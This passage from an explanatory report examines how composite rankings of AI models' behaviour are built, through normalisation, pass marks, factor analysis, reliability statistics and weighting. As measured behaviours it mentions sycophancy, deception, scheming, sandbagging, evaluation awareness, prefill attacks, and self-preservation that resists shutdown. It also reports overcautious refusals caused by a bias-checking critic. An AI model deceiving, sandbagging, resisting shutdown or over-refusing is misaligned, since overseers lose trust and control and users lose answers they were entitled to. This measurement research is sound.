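Adding D puts B ahead of A. B previously had the worst sycophancy result and scored 0. D's result of 60 widens the range from 20 points to 30, so B now scores (70 − 60) ÷ 30 = 0.333. On overconfidence, the range widens from 14 points to 26, which raises B's score from 0.786 to 0.885. A's scores stay the same because it still has the best result on two measures (1 each) and the worst on honesty (0).

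Adding D has in effect changed the relative weight of the behaviours. A's 20-point lead over B on sycophancy used to convert to 1.000 on the common scale and now converts to 0.667. B's 19-point lead on honesty still converts to 1.000, because D's honesty result lies inside the existing range.

This is a rank reversal, a change in the order of two models whose own results have not changed. García-Cascales and Lamata (2012), in *On rank reversal and TOPSIS method*, trace such reversals to the way a new option compares with the old ones on each criterion. The invented example bears this out. If D had scored 50 on honesty instead of 70, it would have stretched that range too, A would have risen to 0.789, and A would have stayed ahead of B's 0.739. Shyur and Shih (2024), in *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, study the effect of strong newcomers, which can do the same by raising the top of a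 range. (TOPSIS is a method that ranks options by how close they come to an ideal one.)

Z-scores do not prevent the reversal here. Adding D raises A's average z-score from 0.28 to 0.31 and B's from 0.09 to 0.51, because D changes the mean and standard deviation of every measure.

This problem especially affects leaderboards because they constantly add new models and retire old ones. Nardo and colleagues note that when new data change the minimum or maximum, the builder must recalculate the old scores to keep them comparable. Scores would then change for models that nobody had retested. The company behind B could even gain first place by persuading the evaluator to list a bad model.

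### Fixed anchors

Fixed anchors avoid the reversal because each model's score depends only on its own result and two constants. With a floor of 0 and a target of 100 on every measure, A scores 0.757, B 0.743 and C 0.720, whether or not the ranking includes D, which scores 0.600. Prolific's pass rate already has such anchors, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

The evaluator's choice of anchors can still decide the order. Suppose the evaluator sets the honesty anchors at 50 (unacceptable) and 90 (good enough), and keeps 0 and 100 for the other two measures. One point of honesty is then worth 1/40 instead of 1/100. A's average falls to 0.645 and B's to 0.727, which puts B first. Fixed anchors therefore make the ranking stable but not neutral. Their advantage is that the evaluator can publish and defend them before seeing any results.

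The ends of a measure's possible range are not always sensible anchors. Calibration error could in principle approach 100 points, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did badly on the hard factual test MSQA, had errors of 34.1 and 39.1. With anchors of 100 and 0, they score 0.659 and 0.609, a difference of 0.05. If the worst anchor is 50 instead of 100, the difference doubles to 0.10, so the choice of anchors helps determine a measure's effective weight.

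Liu and Ren encountered the problem of moving anchors in their benchmark. One of their measures estimates how far two answers differ in content, and its raw values ranged from 0.158 to 0.210. They divided these by the 95th percentile of the eight models' values, which was 0.199, and capped the results at 1. The scaled values ranged from 0.795 to 1.000, so a gap of 0.052 between the lowest and highest values became 0.205. Min-max scaling would have widened that gap to 1.

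With only eight models, such a ceiling depends heavily on the model with the highest value, here DeepSeek-V3.2. Without that model, the same rule would put the ceiling at about 0.178 and raise the scaled values of the other seven by 10 to 12%. Liu and Ren call this dependence a design flaw and recommend fixing the ceiling at 0.199 in the next version. The flaw did not determine their published order, which stayed the same when they used the highest value as the ceiling.

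A fixed ceiling also needs updating. If later models all exceed 0.199 and the evaluator still caps scores at 1, they will all receive the same score. The evaluator then has to raise the ceiling, recalculate the older scores and publish the change.

### Pass marks

A pass mark is the crudest way to rescale a measure, since it turns every result into 0 or 1. With the pass mark of 4 that Petrova and Burden use, Grok 4.1 is 8th of 24 models, but by average score on the same transcripts it falls to 11th, behind Kimi K2 and two others:

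| Model | Pass rate | Place by pass rate | Average score | Place by average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 66.7% | 8 | 3.72 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6% | 9 | 3.81 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.9% | 10 | 3.80 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.6% | 11 | 3.77 | 10 |

Across 904 scenarios, Grok 4.1 passed about one more scenario than Kimi K2 but received roughly 80 fewer points from the judge. It must have had more bare passes of 4, worse marks when it failed, or both, but the two totals don't show which. Petrova and Burden caution that neighbouring models in this part of the table often differ by less than the measurement uncertainty, so the swap is stronger evidence that the scoring rule matters than that any of the four models behaves best.

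A cut-off discards the severity of failures. Suppose the sycophancy results of the invented models A and B came from ten conversations each, with a pass mark of 4. A received nine scores of 4 and one of 1, for a pass rate of 90% and an average of 3.7. B received seven scores of 5 and three of 3, for a pass rate of 70% and an average of 4.4. A capitulated completely in its one failure, while B's three failures were borderline. If the pass mark were 3, B would pass all ten conversations and A would still pass nine.

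This choice can change the composite ranking. If the evaluator scales the average scores with anchors of 1 and 5, A gets 67.5 out of 100 for sycophancy and B gets 85. With the honesty and overconfidence scores unchanged, A's overall average falls to 68.2 and B's rises to 79.3, which puts B first.

Averaging also has a weakness, because it treats the steps between scores as equal. In Prolific's rubric, 1 means the model did exactly what the scenario was designed to provoke, 2 means concerning, 3 means borderline, and 4 means good with minor imperfections. Nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 4. A pass mark makes sense for conduct that either happened or didn't, such as disclosing a patient's address. For conduct that comes in degrees, such as flattery, the evaluator can publish how many transcripts received each score so that readers can apply their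 own pass mark.

Evaluators can also apply thresholds to whole models instead of single transcripts. Nardo and colleagues describe a European innovation index that gave a country +1 for each indicator at least 20% above the average, −1 for each one more than 20% below it, and 0 otherwise, so a country 25% above the average on an indicator received the same credit as one 300% above it. Letter grades and star ratings for models lose information in the same way.

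### Measures on which every model does well

A measure has a ceiling effect when nearly all models score close to the maximum. Evaluation awareness had one in Petrova and Burden's tests, where the best and worst models' averages were only 0.60 points apart. The gap was 0.72 for corrigibility and 0.74 for self-preferential bias (a model favouring its own continuation), compared with 3.78 for protecting sensitive data.

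In a plain average of the 37 behaviours, evaluation awareness can contribute at most 0.60 ÷ 37 = 0.016 points to the gap between two models, and data protection at most 0.102. A measure near its ceiling has almost no influence on a raw average. Min-max scaling would give both measures the same range, so one point on evaluation awareness would count 6.3 times as much as one point on data protection. Z-scores would have a similar effect if the standard deviations are roughly proportional to the spreads.

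Much of the difference between models that scaling enlarges may be due to chance. The 904 scenarios average about 24 per behaviour. If evaluation awareness has about that many, one transcript scoring 1 instead of 5 would lower a model's average by 0.17. That is more than a quarter of the gap between the best and worst models on evaluation awareness, but less than a twentieth of the gap on data protection.

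Such an enlarged difference can change which model comes first. Suppose the evaluator adds refusal of plainly dangerous requests as a fourth measure, on which A, B and C score 98, 99 and 97. The raw averages are 81.3, 80.5 and 78.3, so A stays ahead. Min-max scaling turns B's one-point lead over A on the new measure into 0.5, and B overtakes A by 0.696 to 0.625. B also wins with z-scores, by 0.37 to 0.21. If the new measure consists of 100 tests, this change in the ranking depends on a single conversation.

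When every model gets the same result, the formulas cannot be used, because they divide by the range or the standard deviation and both are zero. Petrova and Burden found 27 such scenarios and removed them before a statistical analysis that used standardised scores.

Liu and Ren recommend removing or replacing questions on which all models do equally well or equally badly, because these cost money to run and do not help tell models apart. This is sound advice for a ranking, but it can remove a behaviour that users care about. A model that helps with 3% of dangerous requests does so three times as often as one that helps with 1%, and this may matter more than a 10-point difference in flattery. The evaluator has to run more tests or harder ones to find out whether such a difference is real, since normalisation enlarges the difference and its error by the same factor.

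## Whether the behaviours measure one thing

An average of several behavioural measures is most informative when models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The average then shows roughly how a model does on each measure, and the choice of weights hardly affects the ranking. If the measures are not correlated, changing the weights can change which model ranks first, and models with very different strengths and weaknesses can get the same average.

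Two studies from 2026 tested whether different behaviours measure one thing in real models, and their results appear to contradict each other. Petrova and Burden concluded that their 37 behaviours reflect one general tendency. Gringras, in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, at first found no reliability in a composite of four safety tests.

### Agreement and conflict in the invented example

A correlation shows how closely two measures move together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (no linear relationship) to −1 (perfectly opposed). Across the invented models A, B and C, sycophancy and honesty have a correlation of −0.98, because A is the best at resisting flattery and the worst at honesty, while B is worst at the first and best at the second. Overconfidence has a correlation of 0.26 with sycophancy and −0.45 with honesty.

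The order therefore depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, the order is A, B, C. If honesty counts double, B scores 75.8, C 72.8 and A 72.0, so A falls from first to last.

Now suppose the honesty results of A and B were swapped, so that A had 80 and B had 61. The correlation between sycophancy and honesty would be 0.95, and A would beat both other models on all three measures, so it would come first under any positive weights.

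### Three statistics

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the measures that best separates the models. It starts from z-scores, so that every measure has the same spread:

first component = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₖzₖ, where a₁² + a₂² + … + aₖ² = 1

The analysis finds the coefficients a₁ to aₖ that give this sum the largest possible variance (the square of the standard deviation). Dividing that variance by the number of measures, k, gives the share of all the differences between models that the first component explains. Each measure's loading is its correlation with the component.

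The first component can explain most of the variance even when the measures conflict. For A, B and C, it explains 73%, but the loadings are 0.94 for sycophancy, −0.99 for honesty and 0.58 for overconfidence. It mostly separates models that resist flattery from models that are honest. A first component supports a single score only if all its loadings have the same sign once every measure is scored in the same direction.

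Cronbach's alpha does react to conflict. It compares the variance of the models' totals with the variances of the separate measures:

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the measures' variances ÷ variance of the totals)

If the measures agree, the same models tend to do well on all of them, so the totals spread out and alpha gets close to 1. If the measures conflict, each model's good and bad results cancel, which keeps the totals close together and lowers alpha. The totals for A, B and C are 227, 223 and 216, and alpha is −10.7. Exchanging the honesty results of A and B changes the totals to 246, 204 and 216 and raises alpha to 0.69.

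The generalisability coefficient, or G, treats the tests as a sample from a larger set that the evaluator could have used. It estimates how well the differences between models would hold up with other tests:

G = L ÷ (L + D ÷ n)

L is the variance in the models' underlying overall levels. D is the variance that arises because models do relatively better on some tests than on others, including by chance, and n is the number of tests. If L is 10 and D is 40, four tests give a G of 0.5 and sixteen give 0.8. When only the tests vary, G equals alpha, except that analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero. Varying the testing conditions as well adds further terms to the denominator.

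### One factor behind 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden applied the first two statistics to their 24 models. The correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive in 95.3% of cases and averaged 0.540. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. Alpha was 0.978.

They also checked how large the first component would be by chance. In random data with the same number of models and behaviours, the first component's variance exceeded 5.34 only 5% of the time. In the real data it was 22.28.

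Sycophancy had a loading of 0.885 and deception had a loading of 0.955. The square of a loading is the share of a behaviour's variance that the component accounts for, which was 78% for sycophancy and 91% for deception. The share was only 24% for prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply, and 5% for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The analysis did not include overconfidence, so it cannot show whether overconfidence varies with sycophancy and deception.

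With correlations this high, the weights make little difference to the broad order. An average correlation of 0.540 implies that composites made from two random halves of the 37 behaviours would correlate at about 0.96, despite having no behaviour in common. Models with similar scores could still change places, and those ranked 6th to 18th all had average scores between 3.45 and 4.00.

Petrova and Burden present the positive correlations, the large first component and the high alpha as several indicators that converge. They are closer to one indicator, because all three come from the same table of correlations. With z-scores, alpha depends only on the number of measures and their average correlation, r:

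alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For 37 behaviours with an average correlation of 0.540, the standardised Cronbach's alpha is 0.978. The same average correlation means that the first principal component must explain at least 55% of the variance. But a long list can produce a high alpha even when the correlations are weak. If the average correlation were only 0.2, alpha for 37 behaviours would still be 0.90.

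The correlations are less certain than these figures suggest. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they couldn't run the standard checks on whether a sample is large enough for this kind of analysis, because there are more behaviours than models. The 24 models also come from only nine developers, and models from the same developer probably share training methods and data. Some behaviours overlap almost by definition, such as deception and strategic deception, which have a correlation of 0.932. Overlapping definitions can't fully explain the high correlations, though, since the highest (0.936) is between deception and boundary erosion, in which a user gradually escalates from innocent to inappropriate requests.

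Using one judge for every behaviour could also raise the correlations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 37 behaviours, and if it generally favours a careful, articulate style, models with that style score higher on every one. The comparison with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges showed that Claude Opus 4.5 did not favour Claude models, but all three judges could favour the same style. An evaluator could test this by assigning different behaviours to different judges and checking whether the correlations remain.

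The correlations also depend on the range of models, because wide differences in general quality make scores on all the behaviours rise together. The ranking runs from small open models such as Qwen3 14B to the most advanced commercial ones, and closed models averaged 4.05 against 3.41 for open ones. If the models' general quality varied half as much, while their particular strengths and weaknesses varied as before, the average correlation would fall from 0.54 to about 0.23, and the first component might explain only a quarter of the variance.

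Buyers often choose between models within such a narrow range. OpenAI's models had the best average for robustness (4.43, against 3.92 for Anthropic's), but honesty was their weak area, at 3.90. Anthropic's models averaged 4.77 on safety and 4.73 on non-manipulation. The general factor is good evidence that Claude 4.5 Sonnet behaves better than Mistral Large 3 on most things, but it helps much less in choosing between Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2.

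### Four tests and a coefficient near zero

Gringras set out to study scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times before giving an answer. Six models answered 2,617 questions directly and through three scaffolds, which makes 62,808 responses. The questions came from four tests:

- BBQ: whether the model relies on social stereotypes
- TruthfulQA: whether it repeats common misconceptions
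- a sycophancy test: whether it adopts a user's opinion
- XSTest and OR-Bench, combined: whether it refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones

Gringras pre-registered the study, publicly fixing its four hypotheses before collecting the data. None of them concerned the reliability of a composite, so the reliability result does not have the same protection against choices made afterwards.

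In the first version, from March 2026, G was 0.000 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.752). Gringras concluded that models' rankings reversed so completely between tests that combining them was "statistically incoherent". A blog post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, called separate reporting a mathematical necessity, at least for these tests.

The revised version no longer supports such a strong conclusion. Gringras found that 2,000 sycophancy responses attributed to Gemini 3 Pro had come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first version's example of a reversal was Gemini, which ranked second on BBQ but last on sycophancy, so the example had combined results from two models. Gringras removed these responses and about 700 others, which left 60,112. Because Gemini 3 Pro then had no sycophancy results, the main calculation could use only five models.

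| Data | G | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First version, six models | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.752 |
| Revised version, five models | 0.251 | 0.000 to 0.879 |
| Revised version, without the sycophancy test | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Revised version, six models, using a method that allows missing results | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

These intervals include values of G that would make a composite worthless and values that would make it very good. They come from a bootstrap that recalculates G 10,000 times, each time on five models drawn at random from the original five, with repeats allowed. Only about 4% of draws contain all five models, and the average draw contains 3.4 different ones. More questions would not solve this problem, because G concerns differences between models and there are only five of them. The data cannot establish that a composite is unreliable, as Gringras acknowledges in the revised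 paper. Gringras still argues, reasonably, against basing a decision to deploy a model on a single score whose reliability nobody has demonstrated.

The two studies' results, an alpha of 0.978 and a G of 0.251, are also easier to reconcile than they appear. Alpha and G measure nearly the same thing, but Petrova and Burden had 37 measures and Gringras had four. With the same average correlation of 0.540, four behaviours would have an alpha of 0.82, which is inside the revised interval. If the models also varied half as much in general quality, alpha would be about 0.54. Gringras estimates that twelve tests and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51, whereas in the first version it remained at zero.

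The studies differ on sycophancy. In one, it fits closely with the other behaviours, but in the other, removing it more than doubles G. Both tests are called sycophancy tests, but they use different kinds of question. Petrova and Burden's scenarios often have a right answer, such as that a business losing $90 on each customer has a problem. In the test that Gringras used, the user states an opinion before asking for the model's. A model could hold firm on arithmetic but defer to the user on politics, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that correlations found with one sycophancy test apply to another.

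Scaffolds also affected the ranking. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy in 49.0% of cases when answering directly and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4 improved from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between the two models shrank from 38 points to 2.4.

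### How the answer format changes the scores

Gringras noticed that map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing on the parts of a question. That led to a separate experiment in which five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They answered each version twice, once directly and once through a variant of map-reduce that passed on the whole question, for a total of 4,400 responses. The last two tests in the table measure knowledge and serve as controls.

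| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The safety scores rose by roughly 5 to 20 points when the answer options were removed. The blog post reported a difference of 16.2 points for BBQ, but the revised paper reduces it to 4.8.

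A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and scoring. A judge that was lenient on everything would have raised both knowledge scores, and neither went up. The judge could still have been lenient on sycophancy alone, and the test of facts about AI had only ten questions. The sycophancy result may have arisen because a multiple-choice question includes the flattering answer, whereas in an open-ended one the model would have to produce it.

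If every model had gained the same amount, the ranking would not have changed. The gains were very uneven:

| Model | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Sycophancy, open-ended | BBQ, multiple choice | BBQ, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
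| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 94.2% | 97.5% |

GPT-5.2 is the least sycophantic model on multiple-choice questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 overtakes it by 15 points in open-ended answers. Mistral Large 2 also overtakes DeepSeek V3.2 in open-ended answers.

The format also affects whether the two behaviours seem related. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 is best on sycophancy and worst on BBQ, and the correlation between the two tests across the five models is −0.57. In open-ended form, the correlation is 0.80. With five models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and the second depends largely on three unsafe answers by Llama 4 Maverick. But an evaluator could easily have reported a conflict between the behaviours from the multiple-choice results alone, or a common factor from the open-ended results alone. To find out whether the tests measure one thing, an evaluator needs to test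 each behaviour in more than one format. Otherwise, the effects of format will look like differences in how the models behave.

### The exception for self-preservation

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, −0.113. Petrova and Burden suggest that this reflects a fundamental tension in alignment, since a useful model must persist with its goals yet accept interruption and shutdown. But a high score on this behaviour means that the model accepts shutdown, so the negative loading appears to contradict their conclusion that better-aligned models preserve themselves less.

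The loading is too small to support either interpretation. With 24 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.113 runs from about −0.49 to 0.30. The strongest negative correlation between self-preservation and another behaviour is −0.260, with rejecting harmful system prompts. Even that is not statistically significant, because a single pair would need a correlation of roughly 0.40 or more in either direction.

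The analysis suggests that self-preservation has little to do with the other scores. The component accounts for about 1% of the variance in self-preservation, so a high composite score is not evidence that a model accepts being shut down. An evaluator who cares about shutdown has to report self-preservation separately. The kill-switch scenario also measures only a model's stated preferences. Petrova and Burden warn that a model may endorse human oversight in principle but resist shutdown when its goals are at stake.

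### Overlap with general capability

A common factor could reflect how capable the models are instead of how well they behave. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests, including TruthfulQA, correlate strongly with general capability. A developer can then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But scores on Machiavelli, one of the six tests in the Risk Index, correlated negatively with capability.

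Petrova and Burden compared their general factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests of skill. For the 19 models that had both scores, the correlation was 0.72, so the two measures share about half their variance (0.72² = 0.52). With only 19 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.39 to 0.88, which corresponds to a shared variance of 16% to 78%.

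Even a good test of behaviour will probably measure skill to some extent. In one scenario, a user moves step by step from asking for advice about passwords to trying to get into someone else's account. A model needs some skill to recognise this pattern before it can decline to help. Developers with large budgets may also spend more on both skill and conduct, so the two could rise together without one causing the other.

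Capability probably doesn't explain the whole factor. If all behaviours were equally related to the factor, and capability affected them only through it, removing the effect of capability would lower their average correlation from 0.54 to about 0.36. The ranking of individual models also doesn't always follow capability. Gemini 3 Pro, which led the Center for AI Safety's skill leaderboards in late 2025, came sixth in Petrova and Burden's ranking, one place behind the smaller GPT-5 Mini.

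Honesty in the narrow sense, meaning whether a model's statements match its own beliefs, may be largely separate from capability. Petrova and Burden report that the MASK study, which measures honesty this way, found no correlation between the two. MASK gives no credit for knowing more facts, whereas TruthfulQA counts correct answers, so a model can score higher on it by knowing more without being more honest. A composite that used TruthfulQA to measure honesty would therefore reward capability more than one that used MASK. An evaluator can show this by publishing each measure's correlation with a capability index next to the ranking.

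### When one behaviour improves and another gets worse

Petrova and Burden suggest that if behaviours correlate, training a model on one may improve the others. But their data compare different models at one time, so they cannot show what happens when a developer changes a single model. In aiXamine, GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than GPT-4o but did much worse on privacy, even though the two abilities might well correlate across many different models.

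Gringras provides more direct evidence, because the same models answered the same questions with and without a critic. The critic is a second copy of the model that reviews the first answer for anything unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false, and the first copy may then revise it. The critic raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points and resistance to sycophancy by 2.1, but lowered BBQ scores by 7.6 and the combined refusal test by 0.5. An equal-weight average of the four tests would have fallen by less than half a point, so a reader who saw only the average would have thought the critic made almost no difference.

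The loss on BBQ came from excessive caution. The critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions that the passage doesn't answer, where the right response is to say so. But accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage did contain the answer. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave six models increasingly forceful instructions to check for bias. The most forceful version lowered BBQ accuracy in all of them, by amounts ranging from 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. The models tended to reply that the answer could not be determined even when the passage gave it.

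This trade-off may be avoidable. In an exploratory test with DeepSeek V3.2, a third copy of the model reviewed the bias checker's corrections and reversed 26 of 29 that had gone too far. Accuracy on 150 questions was 88.7% with this extra step and 80.7% without it.

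## Choosing the weights

In an average, the weights determine how much a model must gain on one behaviour to make up for a loss on another. With equal weights, a model can lose a point on honesty, gain a point on resisting flattery and keep the same composite score. If honesty has twice the weight, the model has to gain two points on resisting flattery to make up for the same loss. The OECD handbook notes that people usually think of weights as measures of importance, although in an average they work as trade-offs. It describes them as value judgements whichever method produces them.

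Evaluators can weight every measure equally, or they can set the weights by number of test items, expert judgement, estimated harm or a statistical procedure. They can also let readers choose the weights. These methods often rank different models first.

### How small a change reverses the order

In the invented example, suppose sycophancy and overconfidence have equal weights and honesty has a weight of h. Model A averages 83 on the first two measures and scores 61 on honesty, so its composite is 83(1 − h) + 61h. Written the same way, the three composites are:

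- A = 83 − 22h
- B = 71.5 + 8.5h
- C = 70.5 + 4.5h

A and B tie when honesty's weight, h, is 37.7% (11.5 ÷ 30.5), which is 4.4 percentage points more than it gets under equal weights. B ranks first when h is higher than that, meaning that a point of honesty counts for more than 1.21 points on either of the other measures. A also falls behind C once h passes 47.2%. Giving honesty twice the weight of each other measure raises h to 50%, and the order becomes B, C, A.

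An evaluator can also consider every possible weighting. *A multiple criteria approach for constructing a pandemic impact assessment composite indicator* (2021), which ranks the severity of Covid-19 in Portugal over time, does this by drawing random weights that add up to 1. According to the paper, such simulation is second best to an exact calculation. With three measures, the exact calculation is easy. Each weighting is a point in a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on a different behaviour. Model A ranks first in 57% of the triangle's area, B in 40% and C in 3%.

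C can win only if overconfidence has a weight below 13.1%. With weights of 45% for sycophancy, 50% for honesty and 5% for overconfidence, C scores 76.15, B 75.15 and A 74.80. C is not the best on any measure, but it has decent scores on sycophancy and honesty, which together make up 95% of the weight.

The 57% is a share of the triangle's area, not the probability that A is the best model. The triangle includes weightings that hardly anyone would defend, such as 98% for overconfidence. If every behaviour must have at least 20% of the weight, A leads in 66% of the remaining area, B in 34% and C in none.

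### Equal weights for what?

An evaluator who chooses equal weighting still has to decide what to weight equally. The OECD handbook warns that if grouped indicators all have the same weight, the groups with more indicators have more weight. Prolific's test has three levels: scenarios, behaviours and categories. Its pass rate weights every scenario equally, which gives the categories the weights in the first column of figures.

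| Category | Equal weight per scenario | Equal weight per behaviour | Equal weight per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Manipulation | 26.4% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| Honesty | 24.0% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| Scheming | 18.4% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| Safety | 11.5% | 13.5% | 16.7% |
| Corrigibility | 11.4% | 13.5% | 16.7% |
| Robustness | 8.3% | 8.1% | 16.7% |

Non-Manipulation has 239 scenarios and Robustness has 75, so Non-Manipulation counts more than three times as much in the pass rate. Petrova and Burden attribute the larger number to the range of manipulation tactics that models must resist. They also describe the Robustness attacks as high-impact, yet Robustness has the least weight in the pass rate, and it is the category where the top three models do worst.

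Giving each category equal weight would double the influence of Robustness but create a new imbalance, because Robustness contains three behaviours and Honesty contains eight. Each Robustness behaviour would have 5.6% of the total weight and each Honesty behaviour, such as avoiding sycophancy, would have 2.1%. Resisting prefill attacks would therefore count 2.7 times as much as avoiding sycophancy.

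The low weight of Robustness is probably not the reason Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranks above GPT-5.2. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averages 4.66 overall and 4.03 on Robustness, which implies about 4.72 on the other categories. GPT-5.2 averages 4.53 overall, and giving Robustness more weight cannot raise that average because Robustness is its weakest category. If the other categories keep their relative weights, Robustness would need more than 27% of the total weight before GPT-5.2 could rank above Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But Claude 4.5 Opus is only 0.01 points behind Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so a much smaller change in the weights could reverse their order.

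The level at which weights are equal can matter a great deal when models' scores are close. *Dual Exam* (2026) measures how well models carry out tasks as agents, not how they conduct themselves, but it faces the same choice. It has four domains with different numbers of cases. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks last of six models when every case has equal weight, but second when every domain does. GPT 6 Astra comes first both ways. *Dual Exam* concludes that its main ranking describes performance on that particular collection of tasks and is not a general order of ability. The same caution applies to any behavioural ranking whose weights depend on how many scenarios the evaluator happened to write.

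### Nominal and effective weight

A measure's nominal weight can differ greatly from its influence on the ranking, especially if all models score alike on it. One definition of effective weight is the share of the composite's variance that comes from a measure:

effective weight = w × s × r ÷ S

Here w is the nominal weight, s is the standard deviation of the models' results on the measure, r is the correlation between the measure and the composite, and S is the standard deviation of the composite. The effective weights add up to 100%. An effective weight can be negative, which means the composite tends to fall as that measure rises.

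Liu and Ren's benchmark, which compares models' reports of expert opinion with their own views, shows how far the two kinds of weight can drift apart. Three measures enter a weighted sum, and a bonus for consistency then multiplies the result. For the sum, the formula and the published results of the eight models give these figures:

| Measure | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Change in first-person wording, such as "I think" | 20% | 34% |
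| Change in the share of sentences that take a stance | 50% | 59% |
| Change in the content of the answer | 30% | 7% |

The first two measures have a rank correlation of 0.95, so they reinforce each other. The third is almost unrelated to them and varies little between models. Liu and Ren gave first-person wording the smallest weight because a model can fake it by adding "I think" to an unchanged answer. First-person wording still influences the ranking almost five times as much as the change in content.

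When measures conflict, their effective weights can be negative or exceed 100%. With equal nominal weights, the effective weights in the invented example are 74% for sycophancy, −105% for honesty and 131% for overconfidence. Less honest models therefore tend to score higher, even though honesty has a nominal weight of one third. If that weight rises to 50%, the effective weights become −117% for sycophancy, 205% for honesty and 12% for overconfidence.

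Adjusting the nominal weights cannot always produce the intended effective weights. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo (2013) examined five composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, using a related measure of influence. An indicator's actual influence often differed widely from its stated importance, and correlations between the indicators often meant that no set of non-negative weights could make the two match.

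Differences in spread also affect Prolific's ranking. The best and worst models' average scores differ by 2.46 points on Non-Manipulation but only 0.80 on Corrigibility. Multiplying each spread by the category's share of scenarios gives the most that category can contribute to the gap between two models' overall averages, which is 0.65 points for Non-Manipulation and 0.09 for Corrigibility. Non-Manipulation therefore has about seven times the potential influence of Corrigibility, although its nominal weight is only 2.3 times as large.

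A low effective weight can be acceptable. If every model accepts correction from its users, that behaviour gives a buyer no reason to prefer one model over another. A low weight becomes a problem when the evaluator advertises the ranking as a measure of corrigibility but the order depends on something else. Publishing the effective weights next to the nominal ones would let readers see when this happens.

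### Asking experts

The OECD handbook describes several ways to turn people's opinions into weights. The simplest is budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 points among the measures and the evaluator averages the allocations. The handbook recommends choosing people who know the whole subject over specialists in one indicator. For example, a biodiversity index needs experts on biodiversity rather than experts on birds. For the same reason, a panel of sycophancy researchers would be a poor choice for a behavioural ranking.

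Averaging can give a result that most of the experts reject. Suppose three experts allocate their points as follows:

| Expert | Sycophancy | Honesty | Overconfidence | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40 | 20 | A |
| Second | 30 | 50 | 20 | B |
| Third | 30 | 30 | 40 | A |
| Average | 33.3 | 40 | 26.7 | B |

A ranks first under two of the three experts' budgets, but B leads by 0.13 points under the average budget. The evaluator should therefore publish each expert's budget and the ranking it produces.

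Budget allocation also becomes difficult with more than about ten or twelve measures. An alternative is the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare two measures at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 to 9. The comparisons overlap, so the evaluator can check whether an expert's answers are consistent. Someone who rates honesty above sycophancy, sycophancy above overconfidence, and overconfidence above honesty has contradicted themselves. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly. Three measures need three comparisons, and Prolific's 37 behaviours would need 666.

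In conjoint analysis, people choose between complete profiles, such as the results of A and B without the models' names, instead of saying how important each measure is. The evaluator then works out which weights best explain their choices. This method suits weights because they represent trade-offs, and every choice involves giving something up. It needs many respondents, and their answers depend on how the evaluator frames the profiles.

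Experts may also confuse importance with urgency. The handbook gives the example of an expert who puts more weight on ozone emissions because governments have done too little about them. An AI expert asked for weights soon after a scandal about flattering chatbots might similarly put more weight on sycophancy. That weighting could be right for a ranking meant to influence developers this year, but less suitable for tracking progress over ten years.

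The choice of weighting method can matter as much as the choice of experts. The handbook recalculates an index of technological achievement in 23 countries with five weighting methods. Finland comes first with all five. South Korea is fifth with equal weights and second with the analytic hierarchy process, which puts 46% of the weight on technology exports and university education. Norway ranges from fifth to sixteenth. Changing the method tends to leave a clear leader in first place but moves countries with uneven results by many places.

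### Weighting by expected harm

An evaluator who wants the ranking to reflect consequences can base the weights on how often a situation arises and how much damage a failure does:

expected harm = Σ number of situations × failure rate × harm per failure

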